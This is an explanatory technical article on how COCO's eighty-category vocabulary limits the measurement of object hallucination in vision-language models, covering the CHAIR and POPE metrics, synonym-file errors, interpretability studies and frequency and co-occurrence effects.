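# Limits of COCO's eighty-category vocabulary for studying object hallucination

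## What COCO is and how object hallucination is scored on it

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text and produces text, such as a caption for a photograph or an answer to a question about it. VLMs sometimes describe objects that are not in the picture, an error that researchers call object hallucination. Most of what researchers know about it comes from one image collection, Common Objects in Context (COCO), whose annotators labelled eighty kinds of everyday object. The usual scores on COCO exclude any object outside those eighty categories, whether or not it is in the picture.

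*Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations* (Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues, 2024) describes recent VLMs as typically having three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a set of feature vectors, a mapping network converts those vectors into input for a language model, and the language model produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each new token depends on the image, the user's prompt and the tokens already produced, so an error can come from the text as well as from the image.

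*Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives a typical example of object hallucination. A photograph shows a person riding a skateboard and no bench, but LLaVA, an open VLM used often in this literature, mentions a bench in its response. The error is plausible because skateboarders and benches often appear on the same street, and a reader who cannot see the photograph has no way to catch it. Most work on object hallucination leaves aside other kinds of error, such as wrong colours, counts and positions.

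### How COCO came to have eighty categories

In *Microsoft COCO*, Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) presented a dataset for training and testing programs that detect objects and trace their outlines. They wanted cluttered everyday scenes, but an image search for a single object tends to return a large, centred, unobstructed example. So they searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for pairs of objects ("dog + car") or for an object together with a type of scene, and collected 328,000 images.

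COCO's creators drew candidate categories from the twenty classes of an older dataset, PASCAL VOC, and a subset of the 1,200 most frequent words for visible objects. They also asked several children aged four to eight to name every object they saw indoors and outdoors. The co-authors then scored each of the 272 candidates from 1 to 5, based on how common it was, how useful it would be in applications and how much variety it added. They cut the list to 91, keeping a balance between groups such as animals, vehicles and furniture. They kept all the PASCAL classes and removed categories for which they could not easily collect 5,000 instances.

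The list contains only "things", which are countable objects with a shape, such as a person or a chair. Lin and colleagues left out "stuff" (amorphous background such as sky, street and grass) because they cared about locating individual objects precisely. They also kept to entry-level names, which are the ones people ordinarily use, such as "dog" rather than "mammal" or "German shepherd". They expected labels for stuff and for object parts (faces, hands, wheels) to be useful, but did not collect them at this stage.

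The cut from 91 categories to eighty was mostly due to labelling effort. For the 2014 release, the team collected no outlines for eleven categories. Hats, shoes and eyeglasses had too many instances, while blenders and hair brushes had too few. Mirrors, windows, doors and street signs were ambiguous and difficult to label. Plates were too easy to confuse with bowls, and desks with dining tables. Lin and colleagues wrote that they might add some of these later, but *Semantic Segmentation based Scene Understanding in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) repeats the dataset's later published figures, which still give eighty object categories.

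Eight crowd workers labeled each image. Each worker went through eleven groups of categories and, for every category they saw, dragged its icon onto one example. A category counted as present if any of the eight had marked it, though workers in later stages could reject false positives. COCO's annotation is exhaustive in that workers checked every image for every listed category, so a missing label should mean that the object is absent.

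If each of the eight workers labeling an image has at least an even chance of noticing an object, the chance that all eight miss it is at most 0.5 to the eighth power, or about 0.4%. Lin and colleagues observed how recall rose as they added workers, and estimated that eight find over 99% of the categories present. But their own experts often disagreed about whether a category was present. The average COCO image has labels for 3.5 categories and 7.7 individual objects, along with five captions written by people.

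### CHAIR: scoring a caption

CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) matches the objects named in a caption against the objects annotated in the image. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, defined it in two versions, one per object and one per caption:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{number of hallucinated objects}}{\text{number of all objects mentioned}}$$

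$$\text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{number of captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{number of all captions}}$$

Lower scores are better on both metrics. The scoring program splits a caption into words, reduces plurals to singulars and looks each word up in a list of synonyms, which maps "player", for example, to the category "person". It has a rule for two-word names, so that "hot dog" does not count as a dog. The synonym list introduces some errors. The program counts a word as a mention if it matches one of the eighty categories, and discards all other words before counting.

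A mention counts as correct if the object appears either in COCO's object labels or in one of the five human captions. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using either source alone made the measured hallucination rates too high, because people call many pieces of furniture a "table" that COCO's annotators did not label as a dining table, and leave many labelled objects out of their captions. They give "easier analysis" as their reason for restricting scoring to the eighty categories.

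Two invented captions show the arithmetic.

| Caption | Objects in the image, according to COCO | Mentions that CHAIR counts | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man rides a skateboard past a car and a bench. | person, skateboard, car | person, skateboard, car, bench | bench |
| A cat sleeps on a chair under a mirror. | cat, chair | cat, chair | none |

One of six mentions is wrong, so CHAIRi is 1/6, or 16.7%. One of two captions contains an error, so CHAIRs is 1/2, or 50%. If the second photograph had no mirror in it, a human reader would count two hallucinated objects among seven (28.6%) and an error in each caption (100%). CHAIR would still give 16.7% and 50%, because mirror is one of the eleven categories that COCO's team left without outlines.

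The scores also depend on how much a model writes. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked LLaVA first for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description" of COCO images. The second prompt's captions were about 40% longer, and CHAIRs rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. A model can score well by writing very little. In *THRONE*, Kaul, Li and colleagues (2024) point out that a model would get a perfect score if it named one correct object in the entire test and captioned every other image "A natural scene". Some papers therefore report a measure of coverage alongside CHAIR.

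Newer models hallucinate objects less often, but the problem remains. In *HaloProbe*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) asked models for detailed descriptions of 500 COCO images, with each model always choosing its most probable next token. CHAIRs was 51.6% for LLaVA-1.5, 31.6% for InternVL3.5 and 24.8% for Qwen3-VL.

### POPE: asking yes or no

POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) replaces the caption with yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Li and colleagues built it partly because CHAIR's results varied so much with the prompt. *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) still describes CHAIR and POPE as the two standard tests.

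The original version of POPE uses 500 COCO images, each with more than three annotated objects, and asks six questions per image, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. The difficulty depends on how the absent objects are chosen, and there are three settings. The random setting draws them at random, which for the skateboard photograph might give a toaster, a giraffe and a toothbrush. The popular setting takes the most frequent categories in the whole dataset that the photograph lacks, perhaps a chair, a dining table and a cup. The adversarial setting takes the absent categories that most often occur together with the objects in the photograph, which might include a bench. Li and colleagues chose the popular and adversarial settings because they had found that models tend to hallucinate frequent and co-occurring objects.

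The main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes"). A model can have an F1 in the high sixties without distinguishing present from absent objects. Half the questions have "yes" as their answer, so a model that always answers "yes" has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7%. MultiModal-GPT, one of the five models in the original test, scored almost exactly that.

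POPE also covers less of the list than its use as a general benchmark suggests. Kaul and colleagues calculate that its questions cover at most twelve of the eighty categories per image, or 15%, across all three settings combined.

Studies disagree on whether a model's answers to such questions match what it writes unprompted. Li and colleagues found close agreement in two models. InstructBLIP's captions mentioned none of the 1,303 objects for which it had answered "no", and MiniGPT-4's mentioned only five of 1,445. Kaul and colleagues ranked eleven models by their answers and by a new measure for free descriptions, and found that the two rankings barely agreed (a rank correlation of 0.2). Both results can hold, because a model that answers "yes" to nearly everything will do badly on POPE whatever its captions are like, and Li and colleagues had picked two models with fairly balanced answers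 for their comparison.

### How interpretability research uses the labels

Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a model's output from quantities inside the model, also use CHAIR to label data. *HaloProbe* follows a typical procedure. It generated a detailed caption for each of 5,000 COCO images and ran CHAIR to label every object word as correct or hallucinated. It then matched each word to its first token and recorded the model's internal values at that token. Researchers can use these labels to look for a value that separates hallucinated tokens from correct ones. They usually measure the separation with AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random hallucinated mention above a random correct one, where 0.5 is chance.

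One candidate is attention. A language model processes tokens through a stack of layers (32 in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5), and in each layer, attention weights determine how much information a token takes from each earlier token. In *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024) added up the weight that each object word places on the image. They obtained 1,842 hallucinated and 4,397 real object tokens from 2,000 COCO images. In layers 5 to 18, the real tokens placed more weight on the image, and this difference alone gave an AUROC of up to 0.74. The researchers infer that too little visual information reaches the hallucinated word.

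Two studies cast doubt on that inference, even for COCO's own categories. Zohrabi and colleagues compared words at the same position in the caption and found that attention to the image was mostly as high for hallucinated objects as for real ones, or higher. Attention is lower for hallucinated objects overall because they tend to come late in a caption, after attention to the image has fallen. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, found that a word's position in the caption, with no access to the image or the model, gave an AUROC of 0.83 on LLaVA-1.5-7B, against 0.81 for summed attention. On the newer Qwen3-VL, attention did better than position (0.79 against 0.74), so position may not fully explain why attention predicts hallucination.

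Other studies use hidden states, the vectors that each layer computes for each token. Normally the model converts only the last layer's vector into probabilities for the next word, by multiplying it with a matrix called the unembedding matrix. The logit lens applies the same matrix to earlier layers, which gives a rough reading in words of what a vector encodes halfway through. Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues applied it to the image tokens and defined the model's "internal confidence" in an object *o* as the highest probability that the object's name reaches at any layer *l* and image token *i*:

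$$c_o = \max_{l,\,i}\; p_{l,i}(o)$$

They computed this for all eighty COCO categories on 5,000 images, and it was higher for objects that were present. The formula would work for any word in the model's vocabulary, but the comparison requires knowing whether each object is present, and COCO's labels supply that only for the eighty categories.

A probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states. In the skateboard example, *Causal Decoding* trained a linear probe to predict which objects the image contains, and the probe gave "bench" a high probability at several image tokens. The paper suggests that the error may therefore begin when the model processes the image, before it writes anything. *CLOSE* (2026) reports that probes for hallucination work best about 40% to 60% of the way through the layers. However, such a probe needs labelled examples, and its success shows only that the hidden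 states contain the information, not that the model uses it.

Steering changes the hidden states while the model is running. Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues take the vector for an object's name and subtract its direction from the image tokens. Doing this for one object at a time removed 86% of the hallucinated objects from LLaVA's captions but only 7% of the correct ones, which suggests that hallucinated objects are represented more weakly in the image tokens. *DARE to Mitigate Hallucination* (2026) tested another type of edit on COCO by measuring the model's preference between the truthful and the hallucinated token, and found that the edit often left the final choice unchanged.

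In all of this work, the vocabulary determines which examples an explanation rests on. For example, *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) captioned 5,000 COCO images with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, used the official CHAIR script to sort the object words into truthful and hallucinated, and found that the hallucinated ones depended less on the image. It concluded that hallucinations in VLMs come largely from over-reliance on language priors, meaning which words usually go together. This conclusion about hallucination in general rests on words like "bench", "chair" and "car". The script would have left an invented mirror, window or door out of both groups because the vocabulary doesn't include them.

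Researchers often test remedies for object hallucination on the same eighty categories. For example, *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) evaluates a steering method with CHAIR on 500 COCO images, with POPE in its three settings, and on a separate set of 96 questions.

### The case for COCO

Kaul and colleagues give good reasons for relying on COCO, which they chose for their own benchmark. An object can be called hallucinated only if it is known to be absent from the image, and few datasets allow that. They put COCO's image-level recall at about 99%, citing the 2014 estimate by Lin and colleagues, which was based on eight annotators per image. If this estimate is right, few labels are missing. At 3.5 labelled categories per image, a sample of 5,000 images would lack fewer than 180 category labels, whereas Jiang,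 Chen and colleagues counted 1,842 hallucinated tokens in just 2,000 images. The estimate covers only the categories that annotators were looking for, which excludes objects such as mirrors and hair brushes.

COCO's scenes are complex enough for a model to describe at length. Only 10% of the images contain a single object category, compared with over 60% in ImageNet, a dataset better known for image classification.

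The remaining reason is that many VLMs have trained partly on COCO data, so they should know the categories, and a false "bench" is unlikely to come from not knowing what a bench is. However, a model may behave better on the kinds of images and objects it has trained on than on others. Evidently with this problem in mind, Kaul and colleagues repeated their evaluation on Objects365, a dataset with a larger vocabulary that VLM developers rarely use for training.

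## What the eighty-category list keeps, merges and drops from a caption

Rohrbach and colleagues published CHAIR's script and its synonym file, so anyone can trace what happens to a word in a caption. The script may match the word to the right object, merge it with a different one, drop it, or wrongly count it as an object that the caption doesn't mention.

### One caption, step by step

This invented caption names twelve objects: "A woman sits on a couch with two puppies, a laptop and a cup. Behind her are a guitar, a lamp, a mirror, a rug, a curtain, a pillow and a shelf." Suppose the photograph shows eight of them but no cup, guitar, mirror or curtain.

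The script first lowercases the caption and makes its words singular, so "puppies" becomes "puppy". It then checks each pair of neighbouring words against a set of two-word names. This step keeps "hot dog" as one name. It also turns "baby elephant" into "elephant" and "passenger train" into "train", because "baby" and "passenger" would otherwise count as people. "Toilet seat" becomes "toilet", since "seat" would count as a chair. The invented caption contains none of these pairs.

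Next, the script finds five of the caption's words in the synonym file. It changes "woman" to "person" and "puppy" to "dog", and keeps "couch", "laptop" and "cup" as they are. It drops the other seven objects, along with "sits" and "behind".

Finally, the script compares the caption's objects with COCO's labels and the five human captions, which it processes in the same way. For this photograph, the labels and human captions include person, couch, dog and laptop but no cup, so the script counts the cup as hallucinated.

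| Words in the caption | In the synonym file? | In the photograph? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| woman, couch, puppies, laptop | yes | yes | four correct |
| cup | yes | no | one hallucinated |
| lamp, rug, pillow, shelf | no | yes | not counted |
| guitar, mirror, curtain | no | no | not counted |

CHAIRi is therefore 1/5, or 20%, while the rate over all twelve objects is 4/12, or 33%. If all seven unlisted objects had been in the photograph, the full rate would be lower than CHAIRi, at 1/12, or 8%. Rohrbach and colleagues' script also counts every occurrence of a listed word, so two more mentions of the laptop would lower CHAIRi to 1/7, or 14%, even though the caption would still be wrong about the same objects.

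The dropped words can also change which of two models looks better. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two models each name 100 objects:

| | Listed objects | Wrong | Unlisted objects | Wrong | CHAIRi | Full rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 12 | 20 | 8 | 15% | 20% |
| Model B | 40 | 4 | 60 | 24 | 10% | 28% |

Both models get 40% of the unlisted objects wrong. Model B has the better CHAIR score but the worse full rate, because more of the objects it names are unlisted. If a model were equally accurate on listed and unlisted objects, its CHAIRi would match its full rate whatever share of each it named.

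### Merged words

The synonym file exists because people often don't use COCO's category names. *Hypernymization of named entity-rich captions for grounding-based multi-modal pretraining* (2023) searched COCO's human captions for the exact names and reported an average precision of 0.90 and a recall of only 0.48. For example, people usually write "woman" where the label is "person". *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) gives another reason for merging. If a human caption mentions only a "puppy" and the model writes "dog", a literal comparison would count the dog as hallucinated.

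Rohrbach and colleagues adapted their file from *Neural Baby Talk* (2018), a captioning system that builds sentences around detected objects. Many of the file's entries are not synonyms. Ben-Kish, Yanuka and colleagues (2023) point out in *Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations* that "goose" and "duck" both count as bird, so a caption that calls a goose a "duck" is scored as correct. "Man" and "child" both count as person. The file also groups goats with sheep, pandas with bears, burgers with sandwiches, bagels with donuts and wallets with handbags. Ben-Kish and colleagues checked a sample of CHAIR's results by hand and attribute much of its inaccuracy to these coarse groups.

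Merging can create errors as well as hide them. Desks are among the eleven categories without outlines, yet the synonym file lists "desk" under dining table. A model that correctly mentions a desk can be counted as hallucinating a dining table, unless the image also has a labelled dining table or a human caption says "desk" or "table". "Container" has the same problem because it counts as a bowl.

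Some of the groupings could easily have been different. *Neural Baby Talk* lists "recliner" under chair, whereas CHAIR's file lists it under couch. In a photograph with a labelled chair and no couch, the word would be correct under the first list and a hallucination under the second, unless a human caption also used a word that CHAIR's file lists under couch.

### Dropped words

The list omits some everyday objects. Ben-Kish and colleagues mention shoes and guitars, and show a caption in which CHAIR checks only one object, "scissors".

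The script also misses some words for the eighty categories themselves. Its file has no "mug", "armchair" or two-word "hair dryer", although *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (2026) includes all three in its COCO word list. As a result, a model that mentions a mug that isn't in the image avoids the penalty it would get for a cup. "Glass" counts only as part of "wine glass". The file does include "iPhone", but the capital letter prevents it from ever matching, because the script converts captions to lower case first.

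*nocaps* (2018), a captioning benchmark for objects that COCO's categories do not cover, gives some indication of how many caption nouns disappear in this way. It compared COCO with Open Images, another labelled dataset, and found 39 classes that are not COCO categories but that people mention more than 1,000 times each in COCO's training captions. That makes at least 39,000 mentions outside the eighty categories, though CHAIR's synonym file may catch some of them, as it does "desk".

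*CLOSE* comes closer to a direct measurement for VLMs, though with a different list. It used 500 images from AMBER, a benchmark with its own object vocabulary, and had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 judge in two independent runs whether each noun in the captions was present in the image. The paper counted only nouns on which both runs agreed. By this count, Qwen3-VL-8B named 6,062 objects, of which 3,125 (52%) were not on AMBER's list. Of the 312 hallucinated objects, 153 were not on the list. The share for CHAIR's eighty categories could well be different.

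In the same data, Qwen3-VL-8B was wrong about 5.4% of the listed objects and 4.9% of the unlisted ones. AMBER's list left out half of the model's hallucinations but still gave nearly the right rate, so the kind of distortion in the invented comparison of Models A and B would have been small here. This result covers only one model and one list, and similar rates don't mean that the errors have similar causes.

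Comparing two models is harder. On 100 other AMBER images, with one judgment per noun, *CLOSE* found 75 hallucinated objects in LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions and 85 in Qwen3-VL-8B's. AMBER's list included 57 of LLaVA's and only 38 of Qwen's, so Qwen had more hallucinated objects in total but fewer on the list. Qwen also named far more objects that were present (1,273 against 483), so its overall error rate was lower (6.3% against 13.4%).

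### Misread words

The script can also count words as object mentions when they don't refer to objects. The best-known case is "orange", which is both a COCO category and a colour. A year before CHAIR, *What's in a Question* (2017) reported that people asking about COCO images use "orange" more often to describe something than to name the fruit. *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* leaves the category out of its benchmark.

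To measure how much this matters, *CLOSE* ran the official script on four models' captions for 500 COCO images, then reread the captions with stricter rules. The second reading ignored "orange" as a colour, used only noun rules to reduce words to their base form (so "seated" did not become "seat") and skipped objects in negations such as "no dog". *CLOSE* classed any hallucination that disappeared under these rules as a miscount. The counts below include each category at most once per image.

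| Model | Words per caption | Official hallucinations | Miscounts | "Orange" as a colour | Verb forms such as "seated" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 92 | 431 | 9 (2%) | 2 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 156 | 214 | 51 (24%) | 26 | 24 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 318 | 440 | 127 (29%) | 80 | 44 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 332 | 491 | 140 (29%) | 83 | 57 |

Negations were rare, with at most two per model. For Qwen3-VL-8B, "seated" was miscounted as a chair 22 times and "tied" as a necktie 11 times.

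These miscounts can reverse a ranking. The official CHAIRs was 57.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 50.0% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which makes the newer model look worse. Without the miscounts, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 46.0% and LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 49.4%.

The stricter rules seem to be accurate. Claude Opus 5.5 twice read the 232 distinct items that the rules removed in all of *CLOSE*'s tests with LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. In 221 cases the word did not refer to the listed object, and seven were negations. The other four came from captions of a single image, where the phrase "orange fruit" could mean oranges or fruit of that colour.

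But the rules catch only some of the misreadings. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the remaining 313 hallucinations of Qwen3-VL-8B against the images, again in two passes. In 114 cases, the caption used the word in a different sense. For example, the script had counted "vessel sink", a type of washbasin, as a boat because "vessel" is in the synonym file. Together with the 127 miscounts, 241 of this model's 440 official hallucinations, more than half, came from misreading the caption.

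Another 74 were present in the image or on the boundary of a category. Only 58 were absent according to both passes. These affected 54 of the 500 images, or 11%, compared with the official CHAIRs of 57.8%.

The figure of 58 is probably low, because a further 41 objects were judged absent in only one of the two passes. The passes agreed on 82% of items, and a second model mostly agreed with them on a sample of 60, but no people took part in this check. *CLOSE* also proposes a method for reducing hallucination, and the method's results look better once the miscounts are removed, so an independent repeat would be useful. *CLOSE* cites earlier reports of the same kind of error by Kaul and colleagues and by Petryk, Chan and colleagues (2024) in *ALOHa*.

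Papers that report CHAIR evidently don't all use the same script. Rohrbach and colleagues' 2018 code only turns plurals into singulars, so it would leave "seated" unchanged and then drop it. *CLOSE* describes the official script as also identifying parts of speech and reducing verbs to their base form. A difference of a few CHAIR points between two papers may therefore have nothing to do with the models.

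The 2018 version still makes many mistakes. Judging from its code and synonym file, it counts a pitcher of water as a person (the synonym is meant for baseball pitchers), a "remote beach" as containing a remote control, and a "computer mouse" as both a laptop and a mouse.

The script can also count a misreading as correct. If a human caption mentions an "orange cat", the script adds the fruit to the set of objects in the image. A model that writes "orange cat" then gets credit for two correct objects. *CLOSE* examined only the mentions the script marked as hallucinated, so its audit doesn't show how often this happens.

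### Why longer captions strain the list

The captions that Rohrbach and colleagues scored in 2018 averaged about nine words. Their special rules handle phrases that turn up in such captions, like "baby elephant" and "toilet seat". Qwen3-VL-8B wrote 318 words per image in *CLOSE*'s test. A description that long is likely to cover colours, postures and furnishings, which gives the script many more words to misread. CHAIRs is especially sensitive to this because one misread word is enough to mark the whole caption as hallucinated.

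Length only partly explains why Qwen3-VL-8B's captions had 14 times as many miscounts as LLaVA-1.5-7B's, since they were only 3.5 times as long. *CLOSE* attributes the difference partly to vocabulary, which means a model's style can change its hallucination score. The Qwen models often use "orange" as a colour and write "seated" or "tied" where another model might choose different words.

Scores for the same model can also vary widely between papers. Zohrabi and colleagues reported a CHAIRs of 24.8% for Qwen3-VL, less than half of the 57.8% that *CLOSE* reported. The two papers sampled different COCO images, but that alone is unlikely to produce such a gap. Caption length may explain much of it, since LLaVA's score nearly doubled when Li and colleagues asked for a slightly longer description.

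Misread words also affect interpretability research, because many studies use CHAIR to label tokens as hallucinated. If a quarter of those tokens are colours and verbs, a probe could get a good AUROC partly by learning to recognise "orange" and "seated". *Not All Tokens See Equally* used Qwen2.5-VL-3B and the official script to find that hallucinated words depend less on the image. *CLOSE* tested the 7-billion-parameter version of that model and found that 24% of the hallucinations flagged by the official script were counted by mistake. The finding in *Not All Tokens See Equally* may well hold without such mistakes, but its published labels mix invented objects with correct descriptions, such as "orange" for a cat.

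## How COCO's most frequent categories shape the hallucinations that are observed

The eighty categories also differ enormously in how often they appear. Dataset Ninja, a site that compiles statistics on image datasets, lists how many images contain each category in COCO's 2017 release. These are the ten most frequent, with their share of the 122,218 images that have any labelled object:

| Category | Images | Share |
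|---|---|---|
| person | 66,808 | 55% |
| chair | 13,354 | 11% |
| car | 12,786 | 10% |
| dining table | 12,338 | 10% |
| cup | 9,579 | 8% |
| bottle | 8,880 | 7% |
| bowl | 7,425 | 6% |
| handbag | 7,133 | 6% |
| truck | 6,377 | 5% |
| bench | 5,805 | 5% |

At the other end of the list, COCO's training images contain only about 220 labelled toasters and 200 hair dryers, against some 38,000 chairs.

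### The 2023 finding

In the paper that introduced POPE, Li and colleagues proposed that this imbalance contributes to hallucination. LLaVA and similar models had learned to follow instructions largely from data built on COCO images, so they might have learned to expect whatever COCO shows most often. Li and colleagues had four models caption 2,000 COCO images and checked whether the hallucinated objects belonged to the most frequent categories. Their measure is the hit ratio at *k*:

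$$\text{HR}_A@k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\text{Hit}@k(i)}{\text{Hallucinated}(i)}$$

Here Hallucinated(*i*) is the number of objects the model hallucinated in image *i*, and Hit@*k*(*i*) is how many of those belong to the *k* most frequent categories. A caption with a hallucinated chair, cup and toaster has a ratio of 2/3 at *k* = 10. The final score is the average ratio over *n* images, presumably only those with at least one hallucination, because the ratio is undefined for the others.

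At *k* = 10, the hit ratio was 0.42 for MultiModal-GPT, 0.46 for LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, and 0.55 for mPLUG-Owl. At *k* = 30 it ranged from 0.67 to 0.75. Li and colleagues concluded that VLMs mostly hallucinate objects that are common in their instruction data.

Averaging by image gives a single hallucination in one caption as much weight as five in another, so Li and colleagues also pooled all the hallucinated objects. The table below groups their pooled figures by category frequency. The last row gives the share each group would have if every category were equally likely to be hallucinated.

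| Model | Top 10 | Ranks 11–30 | Ranks 31–60 | Ranks 61–80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 57% | 20% | 18% | 5% |
| LLaVA | 48% | 21% | 21% | 10% |
| MultiModal-GPT | 43% | 26% | 21% | 10% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 45% | 26% | 23% | 7% |
| Equal chances | 12.5% | 25% | 37.5% | 25% |

Only the ten most frequent categories get a larger share of the hallucinations than they would by chance. The next twenty get about their chance share, and the fifty least frequent get much less. But in three of the four models, the categories ranked 41 to 50 accounted for more hallucinations than those ranked 31 to 40 (8.7% against 3.1% for LLaVA). Frequency evidently matters at the extremes, but it predicts hallucination poorly in the middle of the list.

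### What a model that ignored the image would do

Equal chances is a weak comparison, because nobody expects a model to mention toasters as often as people. A more demanding null model is a captioner that never looks at the image. Suppose it names each category at random, at the rate at which that category appears in COCO. If a category is in a share *p* of images, this captioner names it in a share *p* of captions and is wrong in 1 − *p* of those. The top ten's share of all its hallucinations is then:

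$$\frac{\sum_{\text{top 10}} p(1-p)}{\sum_{\text{all 80}} p(1-p)}$$

For people, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.55 × 0.45, or about 0.25 wrong mentions per caption. For chairs it is about 0.10. The ten most frequent categories add up to 0.88. If an average image has 3.5 labelled categories, as Lin and colleagues reported, the other seventy add up to about 2.2, and the top ten would account for about 29% of hallucinations. The 3.5 figure may include some of the eleven categories that COCO's team later left without outlines. If the average were 3.0, the top ten's share would be 34%.

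The four models' shares of 43% to 57% are higher than either figure. Neither a fixed list of eighty names nor guessing at COCO's own rates produces that much concentration. This supports Li and colleagues' observation that the errors cluster on a few categories, but the cause could still be something other than frequency in the training data.

Part of the clustering of hallucinations in frequent categories could instead come from how CHAIR's synonym file groups words. Several of its loosest groups, including those for person, dining table and bowl, belong to categories in the top ten, and a category that covers many words collects more mentions, including wrong ones.

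The shares also leave out unlisted objects, which made up about half of Qwen3-VL-8B's hallucinations in *CLOSE*'s test with AMBER's list. If the same were true of the 2023 captions and COCO's list, the top ten COCO categories would account for only about 22% to 28% of all hallucinated objects. The unlisted half might well be common things too, such as lamps, shelves and windows. Models would then still be hallucinating common objects, but COCO's ten most frequent categories would be a poor guide to which ones.

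The number of hallucinations a category produces also differs from how often a mention of it is wrong. Suppose a model mentions chairs 1,000 times and is wrong 100 times, and mentions toasters ten times and is wrong five times. Chairs then produce twenty times as many hallucinations, but a mention of a toaster is five times as likely to be false. HR@*k* measures only how many hallucinations categories produce, so a low share for rare categories may mean that the models seldom mention them.

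### Co-occurrence

Li and colleagues proposed a second cause, that the objects in an image make a model more likely to hallucinate others that often appear with them. They tested this on images that contain a dining table, ranking the other categories by how often they appear with one in COCO. They used the same formula, but Hit@*k* now counts hallucinated objects among the *k* categories that most often appear with a dining table. Across the four models, the ratio was 0.56 to 0.66 at *k* = 10 and 0.70 to 0.79 at *k* = 20. The equivalent ratios at *k* = 10 were 0.52 to 0.59 for images with a chair and 0.60 to 0.76 for images with a car.

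*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (2025) reports a similar pattern for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The most frequently co-occurring object accounted for 25.9% of the hallucinated objects, and the top five accounted for 67.9%. The paper also reports that 98% of hallucinated objects co-occur with correct ones, but this is less informative if appearing together in a few images is enough to count, because even backpacks and zebras occasionally do so in a dataset of COCO's size.

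However, none of these figures separates co-occurrence from frequency. People, chairs, cups, bottles and bowls are among the most frequent categories, and one would also expect to find them around a dining table. A model that hallucinated frequent objects regardless of the scene would score high on both measures.

The statistics in Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, show how large this overlap can be. CONCOR is a multiple-choice benchmark for contrastive decoding, a group of methods that try to reduce hallucination while the model is writing. Each of its main questions offers one object that is in the image and four that are not. To choose the absent ones, CONCOR computes how often an absent category *o* appears in COCO images that contain a labelled category *a*:

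$$C(a,o) = \frac{N(a,o)}{N(a)}$$

*N*(*a*) is the number of images with *a*, and *N*(*a*,*o*) is the number with both. CONCOR then picks four absent objects for each image:

- the one with the highest *C* for any single object in the image;
- of those remaining, the one with the highest average *C* over all the objects in the image;
- the one with the lowest average;
- one at random.

Chen and colleagues give the example of a photograph labelled backpack, book, cell phone and knife. The first rule picks "person", the second "dining table" and the third "zebra", and the random choice is "sink". The table gives *C* for the first two. The number in brackets is *C* divided by the category's share of all labelled images, using Dataset Ninja's counts. A ratio above 1 means the two objects appear together more often than expected by chance.

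| Object in the photograph | Person also present | Dining table also present |
|---|---|---|
| backpack | 90.4% (1.7) | 5.4% (0.5) |
| book | 41.5% (0.8) | 20.3% (2.0) |
| cell phone | 79.0% (1.4) | 15.0% (1.5) |
| knife | 53.1% (1.0) | 61.7% (6.1) |
| Average | 66.0% | 25.6% |

People appear in about 55% of all labelled COCO images but in only 41.5% of those that contain a book, so a person is less likely when a book is present. The presence of a knife barely changes the likelihood of a person. "Person" still has more than twice the average co-occurrence rate of "dining table", mainly because people are so common in COCO. A model that hallucinates a person in an image with a book could be reflecting the overall frequency of people rather than an association between people and books.

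Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this. It is the logarithm of the ratio in brackets:

$$\text{PMI}(a,o) = \log\frac{P(a,o)}{P(a)\,P(o)} = \log\frac{C(a,o)}{P(o)}$$

Adding the PMI values for the four objects is equivalent to multiplying the ratios, which gives about 1.8 for "person" and 9.7 for "dining table", reversing their ranking. A study that uses raw co-occurrence and one that uses PMI can therefore test quite different objects under the same name.

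The choice of absent objects affects models' accuracy. LLaVA-1.5-7B chose the right object for 70.6% of images when Chen and colleagues drew the absent options at random, and for 58.2% when they chose options that frequently co-occur with the image's contents. Because the co-occurrence rule uses *C*, the 12-point drop mixes the two effects.

Missing labels could also contribute to the drop. An object that is common in a certain kind of scene is more likely to be there without a label, and the benchmark would then count a correct answer as a hallucination. Chen and colleagues tested this by deleting 10% of the object labels on 200 images and rebuilding the questions. They repeated this with many different deletions and took a mild, a median and a severe case. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy was 70% with all the labels and 68% or 71% in the median case, depending on whether small objects were more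 likely to lose their labels. In the severe case it was 65% or 64%. Missing labels can therefore make a model look somewhat worse, but they probably don't account for a gap of 12 points.

### How POPE reuses the same statistics

In POPE's popular setting, the questions about absent objects always cover the three most frequent categories that an image lacks. If a photograph contains a person but no chair, car or dining table, the questions are about those three. If it also lacks a person, they are about a person, a chair and a car. A question about an absent toaster can appear only if the image contains nearly every other COCO category.

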